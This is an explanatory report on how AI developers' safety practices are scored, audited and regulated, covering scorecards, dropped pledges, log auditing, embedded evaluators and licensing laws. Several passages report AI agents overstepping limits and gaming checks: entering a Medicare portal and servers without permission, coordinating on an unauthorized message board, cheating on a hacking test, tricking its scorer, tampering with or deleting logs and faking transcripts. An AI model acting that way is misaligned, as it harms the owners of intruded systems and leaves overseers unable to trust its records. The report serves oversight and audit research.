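The institute also chose to give the six domains equal weight, which can affect the ranking. The Chinese developer Z.ai got a D− overall and finished ahead of xAI, although xAI had slightly better grades for risk assessment and its safety framework. xAI fell behind because it got an F for "current harms", where Z.ai got a C−. Without that domain, the two would be about level. The institute had also just added two indicators to that domain, on safety incidents and military use, so the new criteria may explain part of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh.

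### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the companies did to fulfill them.

They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random, with about the same share of yeses as the final scores, would have agreed half the time. Even yes-or-no questions left much room for judgement, mostly because the commitments were vague.

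The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple did worst, with 4.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The three questions covered cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points, Google and Amazon each got one, and the other 11 companies got none.

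Some of those 11 companies largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. On watermarking, by contrast, companies that make no audio or image models got the full 4 points for labelling the output of such models. Apple's total score was also 4 points. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does, which would remove both distortions.

A company can also earn a point for a small step despite a larger problem. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection got this point, so OpenAI, the top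 scorer, went without it.

A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed what companies do. A company that pays outsiders to report security flaws might have done so without promising to.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they fall into count equally.

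| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers gave less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm commitments, and companies often used these phrases for important steps such as pausing development.

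Stelling and colleagues got the 54% by combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A hypothetical company with these scores would match Anthropic in describing an executive in charge of risk (75%, where the median is zero) and Meta in planning for specific threats (41%). Since some company has already written each part, a developer would struggle to argue that 54% is impossible. But writing a commitment is easier than carrying it out, and 54% is still far below what the researchers would expect of a mature high-risk industry.

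These scores also depend on judgement, because the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't sharp. The researchers published their reasoning and quotations for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them. That helps address a possible conflict of interest, which the researchers disclose. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, had helped the company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third.

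A good score also doesn't mean a framework works. A company can set a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it in time, and still get credit for having a threshold. Or it can ignore its own framework. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally appear.

Seven of the companies that signed the White House commitments appear below with their scores from the other scorecards.

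| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |

The assessments rank developers similarly but give them different scores. OpenAI scores 83% on whether it has published evidence of some step toward each promise, but 33% on how closely its written policy resembles risk management in aviation. A law that required "a score of at least 50%" would be meaningless unless it also specified the criteria.

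### Not done, or not disclosed

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero when they found no adequate public evidence of a practice. The company might have lacked the practice, or had it without disclosing it. Apart from the one on public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything.

Suppose 70 of 100 companies restrict access to their model weights, and 28 of those publish evidence of it. If a metric gives a point only for published evidence, 28 companies get the point and 72 get zero. All 72 zeros correctly show a lack of disclosure, but 42 of them go to companies that do restrict access, so most are wrong as a measure of security.

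The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume official company reports are true. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this information, since a detailed description of their defences would help someone steal the weights.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its training data, its tests for risk and its protection for whistleblowers. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for the six that didn't. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI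 and Midjourney each scored 14.

IBM scored 95 on the index, but 53% for its White House commitments and zero for weight security. The index doesn't measure how good a company's practices are, so a company can score well by being frank about poor ones. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Stanford team also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect the effort companies put into the index.

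The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta fell from 60 to 31, but also that the criteria had changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report, so even a disclosed result may need checking.

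A practice may also not apply to every developer. Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and a company can't be judged on how well it guards weights it has released. The objection is weaker for parts of the index unrelated to openness, such as whistleblowing. Mistral also didn't answer the survey.

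A scorecard could show these differences by replacing the single zero with "confirmed absent", "no evidence" and "not applicable". A regulator with the power to demand documents could then settle the cases marked "no evidence".

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

Staff and spending figures depend on how safety is defined, just as grades do, though they look more objective. A company with 4,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, can raise that share from 5% to 7.5% by moving 100 people who fight spam into the safety department.

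Computing power is the scarcest resource in AI research, so a promise to devote it to safety should be a significant commitment. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) with human intentions. A new team called Superalignment would lead the work.

The figure left out most of what an outsider would need to check it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The promise could mean that the team would have 20 units to use throughout the four years, or that the 20 units would be spread over the period, at 5 a year. If the company's total then grew to 1,000 units, the team would have either 2% or 0.5% of it, and OpenAI could claim to have kept its promise in both cases.

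In May 2024 the two leaders of the team left and OpenAI disbanded it. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. One of the departing leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. This is fairly strong evidence that the team didn't get enough, but it doesn't establish a percentage, and it came from insiders only after the team had broken up.

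OpenAI's cloud supplier could have confirmed how much computing power the company had rented, but not what each job was for. An auditor with the company's own records could see which team ran each job, but would still have to decide whether training a model to follow instructions is alignment research or product development. A checkable pledge would have specified an amount of computing power for each quarter, defined the work that counted, and given someone outside the company access to the records.

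Companies now earn a point on the Stanford index for disclosing how they divide their computing power among the teams that build and release a model. Wan and colleagues found that computing power is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company's record of kept promises also depends on which promises are still in force. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

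A developer such as Anthropic can raise the share of promises it keeps by withdrawing those it would otherwise break. Suppose a company has made 20 promises and is about to break 2 of them. If it breaks them, its record is 18 out of 20, or 90%. If it withdraws them first, its record is 18 out of 18, or 100%. The company's behavior is otherwise the same in both cases, but withdrawing the promises leaves outsiders with less to rely on.

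The change can be defended on the grounds that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals will build the most capable models and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause was worth having because competition would make pausing hard.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which its reviewers called "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. A developer can also act more cautiously than its promises suggest. Later that summer, OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra despite its weaker pledge.

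Developers can drop thresholds as well as promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI published the final framework in August without the thresholds.

Outsiders can partly correct for this by keeping every old version of a policy and scoring a company against the promises it made at the start of the year. They can also count the promises it has removed or softened. Some revisions are sensible, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell those from retreats unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. It also allows fines of up to $1 million when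 a developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Do high scores predict fewer incidents?

Practice metrics are useful for judging safety outcomes only if better practice leads to less harm. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume that it does. The assumption is reasonable, but the available data can't confirm it.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40. But these are industry-wide figures for only two years. Many more people used AI in 2025, and the transparency criteria changed, so incidents would probably have risen and scores fallen even if the two were unrelated.

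Comparing companies looks more promising, though the result at first seems to count against the scorecards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which disclosed the 2026 cases used earlier to compare disclosure times, also have the best grades in the AI Safety Index. This overlap does not show that good practice causes break-ins.

Unequal exposure and disclosure could easily produce this pattern. Suppose a careful company has one incident per million agent runs and a careless one has five. The careful company does 50 million runs a year, notices half of its 50 incidents and discloses 80% of those, or 20. The careless company does 2 million runs a year, notices 10% of its 10 incidents and discloses half of those, or an average of one every two years. The careful company is five times as safe per run but discloses 40 times as many incidents.

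The scores and the incident counts aren't independent either. The AI Safety Index gives credit for reporting serious incidents to governments, so disclosing more can raise both a company's grade and its incident count. But it also has an indicator for a company's record of safety incidents and its response to them, so a bad record can lower the grade directly. A researcher would have to remove both indicators before testing whether the rest of the grade predicts anything.

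Even with perfect data, nine companies are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation between good practice and low incident rates. With a sample that small, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study would detect it less than one time in five.

A better test would set the scores in advance and then compare rates of similar incidents over several years, using the same method to find incidents at each company. It would also measure the effect of each practice separately, because an average of 37 indicators could hide a strong effect of monitoring agents if the other practices had weak effects.

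### The case for measuring practice

Practice metrics are available before an incident occurs. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, 16 days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Among its recommendations was that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before, rather than after, broad internal use. The recommendation didn't predict the intrusion, but it concerned internal use, where the problem arose, when the count of known intrusions was still zero. OpenAI's overall grade of C would not have helped identify the problem, and its grade for risk assessment, where the institute ranked it first, might even have been reassuring.

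These measures also cover things a developer controls, such as whether it monitored a run. A fine for skipping a required precaution is therefore easier to defend as fair than a fine for an unlucky outcome, and the developer knows in advance how to avoid it.

Outsiders can often check these measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In January, a regulator could confirm compliance by reading a contract. Whether the auditor was competent and saw the important records matters far more for safety, but would take more work to find out.

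The easiest practices to check are often the easiest to adopt for show. If a regulator rewards companies for having a framework, they will write one, but they may do less of the safety work that no scorecard covers. The most useful measures track specific practices with a plausible link to a particular harm, such as the share of internal agent runs under full monitoring, the time staff take to escalate an alert, or whether executives can overrule the safety committee. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that power. An outsider could check the rule by reading the company's policy, but would need internal records to count how often the leadership had overruled the group.

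## Who checks the figures

An outsider has to examine the developer's own records to verify most of the metrics closest to the harm. Financial auditors have a routine for this, and it carries over to AI fairly well, though an AI agent may be able to alter the records of its own behaviour.

### Turning a reported figure into a verified one

Suppose a developer reports that its agents took 60 unauthorized actions in a million internal runs last quarter. The developer and the auditor should have agreed before the quarter began on what counts as a run, what counts as unauthorized, and whether to include actions that a monitor blocked. If they wait until the results are in, the developer can choose the definitions that give the lowest number.

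The auditor then needs the original run logs, rather than a spreadsheet prepared from them. It's best to read the logs on the system that stores them, because the developer could edit a copy.

Nobody can read a million logs, so the auditor takes a random sample, and the developer should have no say in which runs it contains. If there are 60 unauthorized actions per million runs, a simple random sample of 10,000 runs would contain less than one on average, so the auditor would do better to look where mistakes are likely. Suppose the developer's monitor raised 2,000 alerts, and staff dismissed 1,940 of them as harmless. The auditor rereads a random 200 of the dismissed alerts and finds that 6 were real. That is 3%, so the 1,940 probably include about 58 real cases, and the developer should have reported about 118 instead of 60. Allowing for chance, the figure lies between roughly 80 and 185.

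Runs that never raised an alert are harder to check. If the auditor reads 10,000 of them and finds nothing, by the rule of three there could still be about 300 unnoticed cases among the other 988,000. Planting test events is a better way to find out what the monitor misses.

Next, the auditor recalculates the figures from the raw logs, including the number of runs. This takes little work and catches ordinary mistakes, such as the duplicate records in the driverless-car data.

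All of this assumes that the logs are complete. To test that, the auditor starts from a source that the safety team doesn't control, such as the bill for computing power, and looks for the matching logs. If the bill shows 1,050,000 runs and only a million have logs, 50,000 are unlogged. That is less than 5%, but the unlogged runs may not be typical. If some agents deleted their own logs to hide what they had done, the unlogged runs could contain more unauthorized actions than all the logged runs combined.

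Finally, the auditor publishes the corrected figure with its margin of error, the method, and a list of what it couldn't check. If the developer can rewrite that list, readers again have to trust the developer.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company.

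The paper defines the levels by access and confidence. The metrics in the last column are an inference from those definitions.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Metrics it could verify |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Test scores and jailbreak resistance of a particular model |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Share of internal runs under monitoring, days from discovery to notification, prevalence figures |
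| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted; not yet feasible | Rates that depend on complete logs, such as unauthorized actions per million runs |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | Claims that something never happened, such as an undisclosed training run |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 auditor could check OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case against the company's security tickets, but would have trouble proving that nobody had deleted an earlier ticket. The metrics that track harm most closely may therefore need audits that nobody can do yet.

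Even AAL-4, which rules out deception, can miss problems that the developer doesn't know about. At the start of July, OpenAI apparently had nothing to hide about the Medicare portal, because it hadn't noticed the intrusion.

The Medicare case does support another of the paper's recommendations, to audit companies as well as models. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a test of one component in isolation as a measure of the overall risk. An audit limited to OpenAI's released products would have missed the model involved.

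They also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of confirming the ones a company prefers. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, as a board created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s oversees the auditors of American public companies.

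Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. That is a reason to look elsewhere for support for its claim that auditing should grow quickly, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

For the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its records on site. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the start of their report, which focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, writes that OpenAI had defined that week as the scope of the incident.

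About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

The researchers' access was less complete than it first appeared. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* explains that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the work grew to six days over three visits after the researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts. They received a more complete set only on the last visit, when they had already done much of their analysis. Their check for missing records worked, but they could only ask about gaps they could see.

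The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for three people to read in six days. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement their report describes as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later remark that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators could read a random sample of 400 messages themselves to estimate how often the AI readers mislabel a message, to within about 5 percentage points.

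This analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR relies on donations for funding, but accepts access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. Credits are a smaller problem than a fee would be, because METR can't pay salaries with them, but a company that supplies them can still limit how deeply an investigator looks. The analysis also used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. That model might overlook the same things as the agents it was judging, so it would be sensible to repeat part of the work with another company's model.

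The transcripts may also be unreliable. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that 7% of the examined transcripts were faked. If that is right, an auditor could follow every step of the procedure and still get the wrong answer, unless it also compared the transcripts with records that the agents couldn't change, such as logs on the victim's servers.

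OpenAI removed some non-public information before the report came out. METR and Redwood said none of it was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that they had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected what they wrote and redacted.

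No contract can remove that worry while developers are free to refuse the next investigation. Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed a more regular process, in which AI companies would log all incidents of this kind and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. METR would prefer that independent researchers do these investigations, or at least review them.

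### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI, which includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out. The companies and the evaluators have since had to negotiate what the evaluators can see, who pays them and who decides what they publish.

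**Publication.** Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

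Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but they may well count the details that show how risky a model is among them. Letting a third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, settle disputes over redactions would help.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an earlier open letter, evaluators had argued against this kind of outside commercial tie. They also asked for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

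Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. These non-profits would not take a fee from the company, but they would still depend on it for access, as METR's experience shows. Self-funding also limits how much checking evaluators can do. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model.

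**Access.** On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that uses rewards | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
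| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work intended mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same resources as its own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among these resources.

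Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

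The timing made the restrictions look worse, because in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an assessor about a missing log, and interviews are one of the few ways to learn about records that nobody has handed over.

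The pilots will also leave most of the metrics in this field unchecked. None of the four groups has the job of counting incidents or timing disclosures, and the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR could help check the detection rate, since it will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, but only in one training run. One claim Apollo will assess is that models haven't tried to subvert oversight during internal use. Confirming this requires complete records, so it will be difficult when Apollo has access only to selected material and approved staff.

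The most useful term in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't check. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A regulator reading the report would then at least know which questions to ask.

### Private regulators with public licences

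In these arrangements, the developer chooses who checks it. The 2019 paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* suggests an alternative. It was written by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum crash rate for driverless cars. It would then license private regulators and require each company to hire one. The regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving the outcomes. The government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences.

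Private regulators could pay for scarce technical expertise and change their methods faster than a government agency could. But AI companies might hire the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the securities' credit ratings and could shop around for a good one.

Paolo Bova and two colleagues examined the problem in a 2023 paper, *Both Eyes Open*. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. They found that encouraging regulators to be strict by paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily backfire, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how carefully their regulator looks.

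For example, suppose careful checking costs a regulator an extra $200,000 a year per client, and the bounty for catching unsafe behaviour is $1 million. A careful regulator never earns the bounty, because its clients know it would catch them and so behave safely. A lax regulator doesn't earn it either, because it doesn't notice when its clients cut corners. The lax regulator comes out $200,000 a year ahead on each client, and others will start to copy it.

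Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose this payment is $500,000 per client. The careful regulator keeps $300,000 after its extra costs. The lax one keeps the full $500,000 unless the government finds out what it missed. Careful checking is therefore more profitable if:

payment × chance that the government discovers a failure > extra cost of careful checking

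In this example, the government has to discover more than 40% of the failures. If it discovers only 5%, the payment has to exceed $4 million. The government can't simply delegate verification to private regulators, because the scheme works only if the government can find out when they are wrong. The numbers are only an illustration, and the result assumes that companies can tell how careful their regulator is, which seems likely when they work with it every day.

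### California's law and the federal bill

A California law, SB 813, and a federal bill, FRONTIER, apply parts of this idea to independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside assessors that a government licenses or designates. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. The comparison uses the July version of the FRONTIER bill from the U.S. House of Representatives.

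| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Nobody | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What an applicant submits | Its qualifications, benchmarks, metrics and methods | A plan covering its metrics and methods, how it will correct failings and how it will keep up with the technology |
| What the assessor examines | In a "covered AI audit", internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Whether precautions are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk |
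| Access to the developer | Whatever the two sides agree | Unredacted records, staff and systems, with any important limits described in the report |
| Regular reports | Yearly, on the IVO's own methods, funding and governance | At least every six months, on the developer, sent to the government and the developer at the same time |
| Effect of a later failure | Not among the listed grounds for suspension | Loss of the licence, unless the IVO has a defence |

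California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for choosing IVOs. In 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced another California bill, AB 1405, which proposed a simpler system with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

Under SB 813, the applicant proposes the metrics and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. This is sensible when nobody knows which metrics work best, and it means each IVO must commit to its methods before seeing a client's results. Outsiders can also audit internal controls well. They can confirm that a company has a procedure for escalating alerts, then sample 100 alerts to see whether staff followed it. But the audit result is still only a proxy for safety outcomes.

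When the agency decides whether to suspend or drop an IVO, it must consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list doesn't include harm caused by a model the IVO had assessed. The agency could perhaps treat a disaster that an IVO should have foreseen as evidence of incompetence, but an IVO with good paperwork would have a strong defence. SB 813 therefore lacks the main feature Bova and colleagues recommend. A practical reason for leaving it out is that the scheme is voluntary, and few organizations would apply if one unlucky client could end their business.

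The FRONTIER bill has IVOs judge whether precautions are adequate, which is much closer to what the public wants to know. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year, and the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The model meets the standard if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1% a year. An IVO that estimates the chance at 0.2% will pass it, and one that estimates 2% will fail it. As with other estimates of rare disasters, nobody could tell from the model's record which IVO was right.

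A developer could also pass by exaggerating the benefits. If it persuades the IVO that the model is worth $100 billion a year, the acceptable risk doubles to 2% without any change in the precautions. The people who benefit may also not be the ones exposed to the risk.

Another requirement in the bill is easier to check. A wider group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor couldn't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit would be similar to the kind in SB 813, but compulsory.

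An IVO could lose its federal licence if its plan was misleading, it didn't follow the plan, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, it broke its other duties under the bill, or a model it had verified failed to meet the risk standard. In the last case, the IVO would keep its licence if it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that solution.

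This is close to the incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend, with the licence in place of the payment. Losing a licence means losing every future client, so even a small chance of discovery may be enough to deter careless checking. If a licence is worth $20 million in future profits, saving $200,000 by checking less carefully isn't worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than one percentage point.

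The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order another assessment at any time, including to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, so the government could discover a failure before a disaster. But two honest IVOs could easily disagree about a tiny probability by a factor of ten, and it would be hard to justify taking away an IVO's licence over such a difference. Even a disaster wouldn't prove that an IVO had judged badly, since a risk that was acceptable on the evidence available can still turn out badly.

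The exception may also make IVOs too cautious in their reports. An IVO is safer if it has already reported a problem, so it has a reason to list every conceivable weakness and recommend fixing all of them. A report with 200 recommendations won't help a regulator find the few that matter. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and estimate how much each one adds to the risk.

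An IVO has little to lose except its licence. The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless a victim can prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. And if only two or three organizations have licences, the government may be reluctant to revoke one, because the largest developers would still need someone to assess them. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The main argument for giving insurers some of this work is that an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk has to pay the claims itself.

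## Attaching penalties, liability and insurance to a metric

A verified figure makes a developer accountable only if consequences for the developer depend on it. The larger those consequences are, the more reliable the figure has to be, because a billion-dollar fine based on a mistake could ruin a careful company.

### Rules on outcomes, conduct and management

In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer sorted regulations by the stage at which the government steps in. The government can tell companies what result to achieve, how to act, or how to plan.

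| Type of rule | Example for AI agents | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Agents must not enter servers without permission | The intrusion, and whose agent did it |
| Conduct | Every internal run must have full monitoring | Whether the monitoring was on |
| Management system | The developer must write a plan for controlling risks and follow it | The plan, and records of what staff did |

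An outcome rule targets what the public cares about and leaves the method to the developer. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, want governments to set outcomes for AI, as they already do for emissions and accident rates. But regulators cannot enforce an outcome rule against an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Compliance with a conduct rule is easier to check, but the regulator has to know which precautions work, and one that suits this year's models may be useless next year.

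Coglianese and Lazer thought management rules were most useful where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one instruction to suit them all. Under one such rule, each American meat plant has to identify the points where contamination could occur and write its own plan for controlling them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill take mostly the same approach, requiring developers to write safety frameworks and comply with them.

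### How large a penalty has to be

Economists have a standard formula for penalties based on outcomes. In a 1998 article, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied it to punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss.

Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of some harm by an amount d. On average it prevents d × harm, so it is worth taking if it costs less than that. The developer saves only the penalties it would otherwise expect to pay, which are d × probability of having to pay × sanction. For the developer to make the right choice, the two amounts must be equal. Cancelling d gives:

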